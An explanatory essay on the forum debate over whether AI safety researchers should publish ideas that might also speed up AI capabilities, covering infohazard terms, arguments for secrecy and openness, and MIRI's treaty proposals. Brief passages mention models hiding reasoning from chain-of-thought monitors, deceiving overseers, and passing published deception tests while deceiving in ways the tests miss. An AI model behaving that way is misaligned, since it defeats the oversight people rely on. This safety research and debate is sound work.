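# Publishing AI capabilities ideas on alignment forums: the dispute over harm and benefit

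## What are people arguing about when they argue over publishing capabilities ideas?

People who work on AI safety often come across ideas that would also make AI systems more powerful. Since about 2018 they have argued over whether to publish such ideas, mostly in posts and comment threads on three connected websites. One side holds that publication brings dangerous AI closer, while the other holds that safety research cannot get far without publication. Nearly everyone involved thinks that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, and few would publish everything or nothing, so much of the argument is about which ideas to withhold.

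Suppose a safety researcher finds a change to a language model that makes its reasoning easier to inspect and also improves its performance. Other safety researchers could use the change to catch a model planning something harmful. A company rushing to build stronger models could also use it, even if it had no interest in safety. People disagree about whether the researcher should post the finding on a public forum.

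The "chain of thought", the text that a model writes on its way to an answer, is a similar case. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, says that thinking out loud both helps models do better at their tasks and gives overseers text they can read.

*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* describes an attempt to move more of a model's reasoning into that text, made by a volunteer team in a research stream of Geodesic Research, a safety organisation. A language model passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers. When the next token is easy to predict, the model can use the later layers' spare computation for planning that never appears in writing. The team added switches at every fifth layer that let the model stop early, hoping that a model with less room for private planning would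 write its plans down. Stopping early also saves computation.

On a small model with 28 layers, the team's standard setting saved 6.4% of the layers on average, while an automated judge's score for coherence fell from 8.9 to 7.5 out of ten. The most aggressive setting saved 22.4%, but coherence fell to 1.1, close to gibberish. This real case is messier than the imagined one because the model used less computation per token but became somewhat worse, and the saving may disappear if it writes more tokens. The team had not yet shown that real reasoning moved into the text, and they warn that the model might learn to write filler. They still offered the saving as a reason for AI companies to adopt the method, though a reader who worries about publication would consider it a harm.

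### The three forums

LessWrong is the oldest of the three sites. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, started it in 2009 as a place to discuss how to reason well, and much of the discussion there is now about AI. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 for technical work. Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only approved members can post there directly. The EA Forum belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. It serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and they discuss AI there alongside global health and animal welfare.

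Everything a member publishes on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, and a member or moderator can promote a LessWrong post to the Alignment Forum. Authors often copy posts between LessWrong and the EA Forum, and many essays start on a personal blog and are then linked on LessWrong.

The readers of these sites include independent researchers, students, academics and employees of the companies that build the largest models. Most posts reach only these readers, but a few spread much further through social media, and authors can rarely predict which. As a precaution, Conjecture, a London AI safety company, counts all three forums as public in its internal secrecy rules, and its staff must assume that nobody can take back what has appeared there.

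As a middle option, alignment researcher Tamsin Leake asked in *publishing alignment research and exfohazards* for a LessWrong feature that would let authors choose who can read each post. Leake also wondered whether the right to post on the Alignment Forum could serve as a rough sign of who can be trusted. Currently, that right doesn't affect who can read the forum.

### Capabilities, alignment and the distance between them

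Capabilities are what AI systems can do. Capabilities research is work that enables them to do more, or to do the same things with less computation. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or humanity intend. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, explains in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (February 2025) that he has come to prefer the broader term "safety", since alignment is one way to achieve safety and may not be the best one.

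These labels describe people's aims better than their results. An advance in capabilities from work done for another purpose, such as safety, is called a capabilities externality, after the economic term for a cost or benefit that falls on third parties. Conjecture treats such advances as a certainty, since it expects some of its staff to learn how to make AI more capable while studying how to align it.

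Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as matching or exceeding humans at most work. To "shorten timelines" is to make that happen sooner, and people on these forums usually use the phrase as an accusation.

Differential progress means advancing safety relative to capabilities, rather than in absolute terms. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work and dangerous AI will arrive in eight, so that safety comes two years late. A researcher then publishes a result that saves alignment one year, reducing the work left to nine years. If the result also brings dangerous AI six months closer, the shortfall drops to eighteen months. If it brings dangerous AI eighteen months closer, the shortfall grows to thirty months, and the world is worse off even though alignment research advanced by the same amount.

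Much of the case for secrecy takes this form, but not everybody accepts the calculation. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* discusses the worry that interpretability (research into how a neural network computes its outputs) might speed up capabilities. It objects that talk of differential progress reduces a complicated situation to single quantities to maximise. Demski would instead ask whether publishing each piece of information raises or lowers the chance that things go wrong. On that view, a result that speeds up AI can still be worth publishing if it makes the AI of the next few years less likely to mislead the people who rely on it.

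A critic in the comments on Demski's post replied that the same improvement may produce both helpful AI and dangerous AI. If a finding brings both forward by one day, the critic argued, the world has lost a day. If that were wrong, alignment researchers who want more helpful AI could hibernate for six months and wake up to it. The two disagree about improvements that help safety work without also removing the main obstacles to dangerous AI. The critic agreed that some exist, but Demski thinks there are enough of them to change what people should work on and publish.

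### The trouble with "infohazard"

Forum users usually call an idea that is too dangerous to share an "infohazard", a term that has caused confusion for years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards*, a post written to clear up misconceptions about the term, starts from this definition. The definition is so broad that one of Bostrom's own examples is a job applicant who loses out to a better-informed rival.

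Two narrower meanings of "information hazard" developed within the broader one. LessWrong's entry *Information Hazards* gives as examples a formula for making cold fusion in a garage, which would endanger everybody, and an idea that causes great mental harm to the person who hears it. *Information Hazards: A Very Simple Typology* classifies the first as a "capability hazard" and the second as a "direct hazard". The name "capability hazard" can cause further confusion because it refers to other people gaining new power to do harm, which need not involve AI.

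The two meanings call for different behaviour. Someone who might come across a spoiler or a deeply distressing idea has a personal reason to avoid it. Someone who knows a cheap way to build a weapon or a more powerful AI may well profit from it, while the harm falls on others. Self-interest won't keep that person quiet, so a group that wants silence has to rely on norms or rules.

Ray (2020), in *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology*, proposed keeping Bostrom's broad sense of "infohazard" and calling knowledge that harms the knower a "cognitohazard". In July 2022, Yudkowsky proposed in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* that "infohazard" be reserved for information that a person would ask not to be told. He wanted a new word for information, such as the DNA sequence of smallpox, that most individuals could safely know but that society would rather nobody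 knew, because its spread would harm the world. He first favoured "sociohazard", then a reader's suggestion of "outfohazard", and settled on "exfohazard".

Yudkowsky worried that "infohazard" had come to sound mysterious because people used it for ideas that hurt whoever hears them, and that it made ordinary cases of dangerous knowledge sound mysterious too. Some readers objected that Bostrom's definition was already established in the literature. Others distrusted any short, respectable word for "information that people should suppress", because a leader could also use it to hide misconduct.

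The word "exfohazard" has only partly caught on. Of two people who later reviewed Yudkowsky's post, one used the word a lot, while the other had never heard anybody say it and thought people outside the forums rarely used "infohazard" to mean information that harms the person who knows it. A correction at the top of Leake's post changes "infohazard" to "exfohazard". Conjecture kept "infohazard", noted that it had two meanings, and applied its own rules only to information that speeds up the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). So in the argument over capabilities, "infohazard" nearly always means what Yudkowsky called an exfohazard.

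### Methods, insights and measurements

The phrase "publishing capabilities ideas" covers at least three different acts, and people often argue about one while their opponents have another in mind.

A method is a procedure that improves systems, such as a piece of code or a training technique. A competent reader can copy it and get the improvement immediately if it works at the scale they need.

An insight is knowledge of how systems work, such as which part of a network does a given job or why a model fails at a given kind of problem. It improves nothing until somebody thinks of a use for it, implements it and finds that it works. The dispute over publishing interpretability research is mostly about how often anyone takes those steps.

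A measurement is knowledge of what systems can do, such as a model's score on a test or the length of the tasks it can finish. Publishing a measurement can draw money and engineers towards an approach that turns out to work, even though it doesn't change any model. It can also alert governments and the public to a danger they had not noticed.

The early-exit post contains all three. The switches and the two-stage training procedure are a method. The claim that models use spare layers to prepare for later tokens is an insight, which earlier researchers had already published. The measurements include the coherence scores and the finding that, at the standard setting, the model stopped early on 47% of tokens. The post could have left out the training procedure, but other safety researchers would then have had little to build on.

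These categories overlap. To report what a language model agent (a program that lets a model plan and take actions in several steps, often with tools) can do, evaluators usually have to describe how they built it, which discloses a little of their method. Conjecture's list of presumed hazards shows another overlap. It begins with code that trains networks faster, then a technique that does so, then a specific theory that leads to such techniques. The last two items involve no new idea. They are letting outsiders know that Conjecture has used a published training technique, and letting them know that it is interested in using one. Conjecture's reason is that the news would attract attention to the technique. This concern is plausible because machine learning produces far more ideas than anyone can test, so a hint about which ones a serious team has chosen could help a competitor.

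An argument about one kind of disclosure does not settle the others. For example, someone can consistently support publishing all test scores while wanting all training tricks kept private.

### The main texts in order

- November 2018: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default.
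- September 2020: Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, called for a shared policy in *Needed: AI infohazard policy*, which LessWrong's index of posts on the subject lists among several from that year.
- July 2022: Yudkowsky proposed the change of vocabulary, and Conjecture published its internal rules.
- April 2023: Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that there are reasons to keep even interpretability research private, and later that month Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed showing the riskier results to a few trusted people first.
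- July 2023: Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, argued that sharing what language models and agents can and cannot do reduces risk on balance.
- November 2023: Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy reported a survey on whether paying for measurements of AI capabilities would do harm.
- May 2024: Leake argued that ideas about AI should pass only between trusted alignment researchers, in private.
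- February 2025: Demski argued that safety researchers should consider working on, and publishing, some kinds of capabilities research.
- May 2026: Daniel Tan, an alignment researcher, suggested that AI companies hold alignment findings they cannot publish.

The dispute was heated in 2023. Posts that link to Soares's include *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, from May, and *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, from October.

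Most of the earlier texts are about what safety researchers should keep from the companies that build AI, but the two latest entries have a different focus. Demski wants those companies to adopt some of what safety researchers know, but concedes that sharing almost any useful insight with them would be a bad idea if the leading ones would press on even when their own AI told them it was unsafe. Tan (2026), in *Notes*, discusses what the companies keep from outside researchers. He suspects they have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they will never release because it is too close to their commercial secrets, such as how they train a model after its initial training on text. He offers this as a guess, and his only evidence is how little detail Anthropic gave in a post on shaping the motivations of its model Claude. If he is right, researchers outside the companies are missing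 safety results for reasons that have little to do with infohazards.

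## How could publishing an alignment idea bring dangerous AI closer?

People who want to withhold alignment ideas usually picture a race between two groups of researchers who can read the same posts. Their argument runs from three premises to a conclusion:

1. Alignment is harder than capabilities, and more of the work has to happen in sequence.
2. Far more people and money go into capabilities than into alignment.
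3. Most insights that are useful for alignment also help capabilities.
4. Open publication therefore helps capabilities, the faster side, more than it helps alignment.

In terms of differential progress, publishing an idea does harm if it brings dangerous AI closer by more years (*c*) than it brings a solution to alignment closer (*a*). The argument that publishing does harm requires that alignment insights sometimes help capabilities, since otherwise *c* would be zero. Two other claims support the argument, and it can hold if only one of them is true. If alignment work has to be done in sequence, *a* may be small, because an idea can save a lot of work without making the solution arrive any sooner. If far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, *c* may be large, because more of them are ready to use the idea.

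It also depends on two assumptions missing from the list. The people building AI must notice the idea and use it, and they must not have been close to finding it themselves. If a company would have had the same idea three months later, publishing it can bring dangerous AI closer by only about three months.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

Some researchers admit that their work advances capabilities but say it advances alignment more. Nate Soares of MIRI answers them with a toy model in *A note about differential technological development*. He supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of these split into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other hundred consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help.

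If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the long pieces of alignment work. A result that brings AGI two years closer leaves 24 years, which is too little time to finish them, even if the same result also completes all 900 years of the other work.

Soares gives Einstein's general theory of relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry as examples of work that takes years in a row. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* repeats these examples and asks readers for ways around the problem. Soares has also argued that alignment researchers do not "stack". An able newcomer usually starts a new line of research instead of speeding up an old one, so four times as many people will not finish in a quarter of the time. Some readers replied that starting many lines helps, since the best of ten attempts will probably beat the best of three. One of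 them granted that each attempt may still need a minimum number of years.

One commenter on *A note about differential technological development* doubted that AGI's arrival date matters most. The commenter cared more about how long it takes to get from a rough understanding of how AGI will work to strongly superintelligent AGI, and guessed that each doubling of that interval is worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. Keeping real systems close to the limit of what is technically possible might lengthen the interval, so holding ideas back could do harm if it let unused potential build up.

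Soares chose his figures for illustration and says his real view is more complicated. The toy model's answer also depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If AGI is ten years away, the 25-year pieces won't be finished in time whether or not anyone publishes, so within the model the lost two years don't matter. The model therefore supports secrecy most strongly for someone who thinks there is barely enough time.

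Hardly anyone disputes that far more people work on AI capabilities than on alignment. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, the number working on alignment is even smaller than outsiders tend to assume. Critics of secrecy cite the same imbalance, arguing that a small group can add little to what a much larger one already produces.

### Leake's version

*Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024) applies the argument to almost everything people write on the subject. Leake argues that research that helps only alignment is very rare, because any design for an aligned AI is a few changes away from an unaligned one, and people make mistakes when they implement designs. Leake worries even more about work that makes AI understandable or helpful, because a helpful AI will help anyone, and most of the people trying to build superintelligence are not trying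 to align it. Leake expects that OpenAI would simply use an insight from interpretability to go faster.

Leake also suspects that people who see the need for alignment reason better than average, and so can work out more of what they need for themselves. Capabilities researchers would then gain more than alignment researchers from reading other people's posts. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied that he thought the opposite was more likely. Someone who changes how a model trains can check at once whether its errors go down, but there is no such test for a theory of how an AI might deceive its overseers. Alignment researchers can therefore go wrong for longer without noticing, and need other people's criticism more.

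In much of the post, Leake discusses authors' reasons for publishing anyway. Some say that an idea is already out there, but Leake replies that publicity comes in degrees, and that if a ship has "85% sailed", nobody should help it to 87%. Few researchers focus on exactly the ideas that would help them most, so reminding them of a known idea can still do harm. Labelling the idea as frightening doesn't help, because readers also learn from the label that the idea is powerful.

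Other authors say their posts have too small an effect to matter. Leake answers that only the direction of the effect counts, because the chance of catastrophe depends on many small contributions. Once an author sees that a post would raise that chance, Leake sees little point in asking by how much.

Leake admits that there is nowhere suitable to share research privately, and advises people to keep their ideas to themselves. Leake says anyone who finds that too difficult should stop thinking about AI and do something else, such as play a video game. Leake accepts that this would make alignment harder to solve, but considers it better than the current practice of posting research on LessWrong and in papers. Leake wants the forum to carry posts that improve people's judgment or persuade capabilities researchers to recognize the danger of their work.

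The answer about small effects works only if an author knows whether a post's effect will be good or bad. Leake says at the start that this is hard to know. When it is unclear, the likely size of the effect has to matter, because it determines how much an author should give up to be cautious. One reader added that people who will accept no capabilities progress can never discuss AI in a group. Another asked how far the rule would extend, and whether Judea Pearl, Alan Turing and Charles Babbage should have published.

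In the comments, Leake said the post had the more modest aim of making people weigh the decision to publish, because too many did so by default. Leake also thought that publishing research on what goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to give it those goals, was usually good, but that even this research could backfire if an irresponsible company used it.

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone defended the worry that making AI more helpful can bring dangerous AI closer. He argued that a system may do what its developer wants in the short term without being safe once it is much more powerful. On this view, techniques that achieve only short-term obedience mostly help companies build what they had already planned, and they make AI more profitable, which attracts investment. The best-known possible example is RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings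 of its answers), though people dispute how much it sped up AI development. If Habryka is right, an idea can do harm by making AI products sell better, even if capabilities researchers learn nothing from it about how intelligence works.

Chan thought the main disagreement was whether existing alignment research helps with alignment at all. He would agree that people should stop doing it if it advances capabilities without helping alignment, but Leake had not argued that it does. Chan believed that alignment work had produced few or no capabilities insights. He asked for examples, which a trusted third party could check if they were too dangerous to publish.

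### When someone else would do it anyway

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) rejects the defence that other people would soon do the same work, which is similar to the defence that an idea is already public. The company argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI should consider it obviously bad to speed up public progress. It accepts that exceptional circumstances might still require this, but says the evidence would have to be much stronger than people usually demand.

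This leaves open whether a particular release speeds up anybody who matters. *People are currently predictably too worried about misuse risks* gives the example of a new open source model. A lot of alignment research relies on such models, while the leading companies probably have far better ones in private and would learn nothing from the release. People still call it a capabilities advance. More broadly, the post complains that hardly anyone estimates these effects in units of time and that people go by "vibes" instead.

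The example is most convincing if only the leading companies can build something dangerous. If companies a year or two behind them could too, helping those companies catch up does some harm even when the frontier doesn't advance.

### Soares's narrower version

Soares's April 2023 post covers only interpretability findings that could significantly improve on the best existing systems. He wanted more people to do interpretability research, guessed that the field was not yet close to such findings, and thought that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected researchers to come across serious capabilities improvements before interpretability became good enough to change humanity's prospects, if it ever did. By then he wanted them to be working in private, perhaps within a network of people who had promised not to use their understanding to push capabilities. He left the decision to the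 researchers, and said that secrecy about direct capabilities research was much more important.

The following month, Soares addressed that direct research in *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, where he called pushing the frontier "highly anti-social" and asked everyone who was doing it on purpose to stop. He did not mean forever, because he thinks humanity has to build AGI eventually, but he expects it to kill everyone if people build it before they understand what they are doing. His request covers research whether or not it is published, but he exempted alignment researchers who sometimes advance capabilities as a side effect they regret.

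One reader objected that the exemption made the request pointless, since anyone likely to read it would claim it. Another replied that many people see advancing the frontier as a benefit and make no such excuse. Soares accepted that some people who simply want to do capabilities research will find a way to call it alignment. A sceptic asked why the request should have any effect, given that China exists.

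Soares and Leake therefore disagree about whether a researcher should publish by default. Leake would have an interpretability researcher withhold everything now, while Soares would let them publish until the work comes close to improving the best systems. Soares's approach requires somebody to notice when the work reaches that point.

### Why a harmless record might not last

A reader of Soares's request argued that alignment and capabilities research cannot be separated cleanly. Good interpretability tools would work like the debugging tools that graphics programmers use, letting a developer look inside a model and see why it fails. The developer could use that knowledge to make the model more honest or better at arithmetic. The reader added that neuroscience might explain how empathy works and also speed up AI, and that research into curiosity might help an AI model what people value and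 also make it a better learner.

A critic asked for one example of a major advance that had depended on interpretability, and said the field had so far had almost no side effects on capabilities. Someone replied with a model design whose paper had cited Anthropic's research on induction heads, a mechanism inside language models. The critic also proposed settling such questions by applying a safety technique to a model and measuring separately whether it became safer and whether it became more capable.

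That test works well for a method but is much less informative about an insight, because any gain comes later.

If Soares's prediction is right, the good record so far is weak evidence about the future. A tool too crude to show that a model is planning to deceive its overseers is probably also too crude to show how to improve it. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, recognised the same problem in his own work, since the ideas he is most likely to regret publishing are the ones that turn out to be useful for alignment. Another reason the record might change came up in a conversation with Habryka. Much progress in machine learning has come from trying modifications and keeping the ones that work. As models become more expensive to train, researchers will find this harder to afford and may start to search interpretability papers for ideas.

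Even if all of this is right, it shows only that *c* will rise along with *a*, not that *c* will rise faster, and Chan started by assuming that research aimed at one problem usually does more for that problem than for a neighbouring one. Soares's prediction is also hard to test in advance, because if interpretability has done no harm so far, it may be harmless or it may not yet be powerful enough to do harm.

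### Are ideas cheap?

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, told Leake that following the post's advice would substantially hurt alignment. He thought alignment researchers should not work directly on capabilities, but he was much less worried about what they might reveal by accident. He argued that ideas that help capabilities a lot are hard to find. Most papers make no real progress, and researchers learn to ignore ideas that lack strong experimental evidence or the backing of someone they respect. Even someone who is right will struggle to convince others, who are busy promoting their own plans. Gao thought the valuable thing was knowing which ideas are correct.

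Chan agreed, although he said his position had softened over the previous year. Many deep learning techniques, such as batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, worked for reasons arguably different from the ones first given. Some brilliant ideas, including much of the work on Bayesian neural networks, led to almost nothing. Newcomers hear about the successes, with explanations that people invented afterwards, and so give insight too much credit.

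He thought that outsiders overrate their own ideas for a related reason. The leading companies keep so much secret that people elsewhere can't easily tell what is new. Someone too scared of an idea to test it may then keep believing in it indefinitely.

*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* urged authors to think carefully about who should see their work, but it now opens with a partial retraction. The writer says they were too new to the field to judge which research was dangerous, and believes that their determination never to advance capabilities, even slightly, slowed their own progress. They credit Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, who had replied that newcomers "wildly overthink the harms of publishing" and that the anxiety drives some of them away. A commenter who feared that the alignment field had done great damage by speeding up AI agreed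 with Nanda about beginners, but was more worried about people who had spent years in the field and made headway on the larger questions.

Chan limited his own objection. If a researcher finds a better way to set a network's starting values, or a trick that uses computer chips more fully, and confirms it in small or medium-sized experiments, he would want that person to think again before publishing. The claim that ideas are easy to come by therefore applies mainly to insights that nobody has yet put into practice, and does little to justify publishing a tested method.

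Wentworth had earlier made a similar case for theoretical work, based on what he called the "nobody cares" model. He argued that people who build AI systems ignore nearly all theory until an impressive demonstration shows that it works or somebody with a reputation takes it up. He concluded that an obscure theorist who gives no such demonstrations can write in public at little risk, unless the work would directly and immediately improve capabilities by a lot.

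Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, replied that the people to worry about were a few pioneers working on the next big idea long before others see it coming, rather than the crowd of ordinary practitioners. If trains were the fastest vehicles in the world, newspapers might follow the construction of a faster one. Someone trying to build the first rocket, who needed better heat-resistant tiles, would skip that news and read everything on tiles, however obscure. An AI pioneer could likewise recognise the missing piece in an alignment post without a demonstration, and use it while ignoring the warnings around it.

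Wentworth was persuaded. So few people did technical work on abstraction, his own topic, that a pioneer looking for such work could easily find him, and might need only a few days to see what the theory was good for. Byrnes's ideal policy was to work out the whole path to AGI without telling anyone, then withhold everything that lies on it, though he conceded that this would be hard to do.

Other readers also objected to relying on obscurity, because research that nobody reads cannot help alignment either, and because more people will look through old posts if the field grows as its members hope. One reader pointed out that when researchers publish in small steps, 95% of the pieces may already be public by the time somebody sees that they add up to a large advance. Wentworth guessed, without offering data, that publishing 95% of the insights would shorten the time before an outsider used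 them by only about 10%, and that publishing all of them without a demonstration would shorten it by about 20%. He compared such work to an unfinished software library, which most programmers would ignore and rewrite from scratch.

Human researchers lack the time to read everything on a forum, but companies can train models on all of it. The person who raised this point in the discussion thought that alignment writing in the training data would mostly do good by making models better at alignment research, though it might also teach them about deception. Others thought the effect would be tiny, since an AI capable of taking over the world could come up with the ideas itself.

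How much the pioneers matter depends on how people will reach AGI. Wentworth thought AGI would most likely come from a few people with deep insight, in which case an obscure piece of theory could be what they need. If progress comes mainly from large experiments and thousands of tested adjustments, as Gao and Chan describe, a pioneer who recognises a promising idea still has most of the work left to do.

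### MIRI's treaty proposals

A norm among forum users restrains only the people who accept it. MIRI now proposes to restrict research for everyone by law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (MIRI, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit both the scale of AI training and "dangerous AI research".

The reasoning resembles the argument for secrecy. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls limits on large training runs a solid start, but warns that better algorithms and hardware will make a potentially lethal AI easier to train. A limit on computing power that is safe today would then become too loose. Article VIII of the draft would therefore restrict research itself in certain sensitive areas, before the question of publication came up.

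MIRI's *Article IX* would give each country an enforcement agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring areas, tells them what the agreement restricts, and penalises violations in proportion to their severity. The agency would also run a secure system for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries". An alignment researcher who stumbled on a restricted improvement could report it there. Leake said in 2024 that researchers had nowhere to take such discoveries.

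Governments would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers. MIRI thinks this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs still allowed under the agreement used only approved methods. They would treat a new algorithm as a sign that someone had broken the rules.

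MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes an earlier text as a preliminary sketch by people who "are not policy experts". In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), MIRI's Aaron Scher acknowledged that verifying compliance and telling the benign from the dangerous would be difficult. Alignment research would be among the hardest cases for an inspector because it can be hard to tell whether it is benign or dangerous, which is also why it divides the forums.

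## What does safety research gain from open publication?

When an alignment researcher publishes an idea, other people can find mistakes in it, build on it, offer its author a job or use it to make a real system safer. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) lists most of these benefits. The post is about mechanistic interpretability, the search for specific mechanisms inside neural networks, but its reasons apply to most alignment research. Hobbhahn and Chan think publication does good as long as it doesn't advance capabilities more than alignment, but admit that this is often hard to predict.

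### Finding mistakes

Chan told Leake that alignment researchers need outside criticism more than capabilities researchers do, because it matters most where nothing else shows that an idea is wrong. A researcher may lose a few days to a useless training trick, but a group can spend years on a mistaken theory of deception, and a stranger's objection may be the first sign that it is wrong. Hobbhahn and Chan add that researchers explain their work better and check their findings more carefully when they expect others to read it.

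A private group can also catch mistakes, and Hobbhahn and Chan themselves think most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small community working on similar topics. One of Leake's readers suggested finding those people and sending drafts only to them. This works if the author knows who can help, but the group is less likely to catch an error that all its members share, since people tend to trust colleagues who already see the problem as they do.

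The forum user 1a3orn favors openness for a different reason, and expects interpretability tools to improve as other software does, through thousands of users who complain, fix a line of documentation or add an option. A tool that only its makers have can't improve this way. People who expect one brilliant insight to solve interpretability see little harm in secrecy, because a small group could have the insight by itself. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further along in five years' time (the six months is a guess) if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. In the same discussion, someone objected that a developer could build an AGI out of well-understood parts and still not understand the AGI.

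### Newcomers, academics and reputations

Alignment researchers often share drafts privately, and newcomers to the field rarely receive them. A student who knows nobody in Berkeley or London can learn only from what is public. Publishing also lets newcomers show what they can do, and one reader asked Leake how anyone could become established as a researcher without it. Organisations also need to show what they can do, because funders want to see results.

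Authors may be poor judges of whether to publish, because they gain the reputation while everyone bears any harm. Another of Leake's readers, who favoured publishing whatever helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, still warned authors about their wish to show off their work.

The field has grown quickly while publishing much of its work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent people work on technical AI safety, up from an estimate of about 300 in 2022. Interpretability is among the three largest categories. The count doesn't show how many people joined because of something they read, and the same years brought more money and much more public attention to AI.

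Universities are the largest pool of possible recruits, but academics seldom count blog posts as research, however good the posts are. Hobbhahn and Chan think mechanistic interpretability suits academic conferences because it is less speculative than other safety work and overlaps with established fields. One of their readers reported that experienced academics often found mechanistic interpretability too ambitious. Academics need to publish steadily, so they choose topics where progress is easier. The reader hoped that more published work would change their minds.

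James Payor, who wants most of this research kept within small groups, thinks that seeking academic prestige attracts the wrong interest. He expects capabilities researchers to give the most credit to whatever helps them, so he compares their approval to a poisoned well. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, gives some idea of what he fears. It defends interpretability partly by arguing that studying attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words, has led to fundamental improvements. It then calls for methods with "a clear path from analysis to improvement". This is a normal aim for an academic, but it means that a safety researcher who recruits such a colleague is working with someone who also wants better models.

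Some of the most valuable recruits to AI safety may not have needed technical papers to become interested. A participant in one forum discussion believed that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known academics to warn about AI, had become interested by reading Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the dangers. Such writing can persuade people without giving them a method for building anything.

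Payor thinks researchers overestimate the benefits of publishing beyond their own group. This surprised one reader, who had the impression that interpretability researchers published too few conference papers. The reader pointed to Anthropic's work on transformer circuits, which traces how language models compute their outputs, and said it could draw many researchers into the subject. Payor admired the work and was glad to have read it, but he expected that publishing it had done harm because it also inspired people who design more powerful models. He would rather recruit through invitation-only workshops.

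Payor conceded that not much had happened yet in either direction. He also had no good answer for independent researchers and small organisations, though he wondered about a website where authors choose their readers. His approach suits members of strong research groups, who need publication least.

### Getting safety methods used

A safety technique only helps once the people building powerful AI use it. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* (October 2023) argues that withholding alignment research will widen the gap between safety researchers and the rest of the AI field. One commenter divided the task into three parts: solve alignment, get every leading company to adopt the solution, and make sure nobody later builds an equally powerful unaligned model. The commenter doubted that a small group "carefully not talking to anyone else" could do the first part, and was very certain it couldn't do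 the other two.

This is a good reason to tell the companies about a finished solution, but a weaker reason to publish every step towards one. The post also gives no example of a company that adopted a safety method because its staff had read about it in openly published work.

Publication may help most with techniques that companies have little commercial reason to develop. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher whose opinion appears in Hobbhahn and Chan's post, points out that many techniques for making a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse. He thinks publishing these may be especially important. Because they reduce performance, they give capabilities researchers little to use, but companies may not want to adopt them either.

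Companies can also use safety research in ways that defeat its purpose. Suppose researchers publish a set of tests for deception. A company might train its models until they pass, and end up with models that deceive people in ways the tests don't cover. Publication would then harm safety without making any model more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore want researchers to keep some tests in reserve.

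One of Leake's readers compared the question to computer security, where people argued for decades about whether to disclose software flaws. A movement called Antisec wanted to keep them secret, but it failed, and disclosure under agreed rules became normal. Another commenter replied that AI is currently more like research that makes viruses more dangerous. Disclosure works in software because the maker can usually fix the flaw. Nobody has a comparable fix for a dangerous AI design, so the second commenter favoured caution until defences can keep up.

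### The headcount argument

One reader doubted that safety researchers have unusually good ideas compared with capabilities researchers at the leading companies, and Leake answered that reasonably good ideas were enough to do damage. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, then tried to compare the harm of publication with its benefits. He thought more than ten times as many people were working on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities full time would speed up capabilities by less than 10%. He supposed that ending publication might slow safety work by 50%.

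A short inequality makes the comparison explicit. Let *T* be the number of years until dangerous AI if safety researchers publish nothing, and *c* the number of years by which publication brings it closer. Let *s* be the fraction by which silence slows safety work. With publication, safety researchers work at full speed for *T* − *c* years. Without it, they have all *T* years but get through only (1 − *s*)*T* years' worth of work. They get more done by publishing if

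*T* − *c* > (1 − *s*)*T*, which simplifies to *c* < *sT*.

Suppose *T* is ten years. If capabilities research goes 10% faster, it covers the same ground in about 9.1 years, so *c* is about 0.9 years. With Greenblatt's 50% for *s*, *sT* is five years, so publishing is clearly better. It would still be better if silence slowed safety work by 10%, but not by 9%.

These figures are based on the assumption that each safety researcher accidentally helps capabilities as much as a full-time capabilities researcher does. The real amount could be smaller or larger. Let *b* be the accidental help from an average safety researcher's publications, measured in full-time capabilities researchers, and let *r* be the number of capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. Capabilities then advance 1 + *b*/*r* times as fast, and publication is better than silence if *b*/*r* < *s*/(1 − *s*). The table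 gives the break-even value of *b*, above which silence is better.

| Silence slows safety work by | *r* = 10 | *r* = 30 | *r* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 25 |
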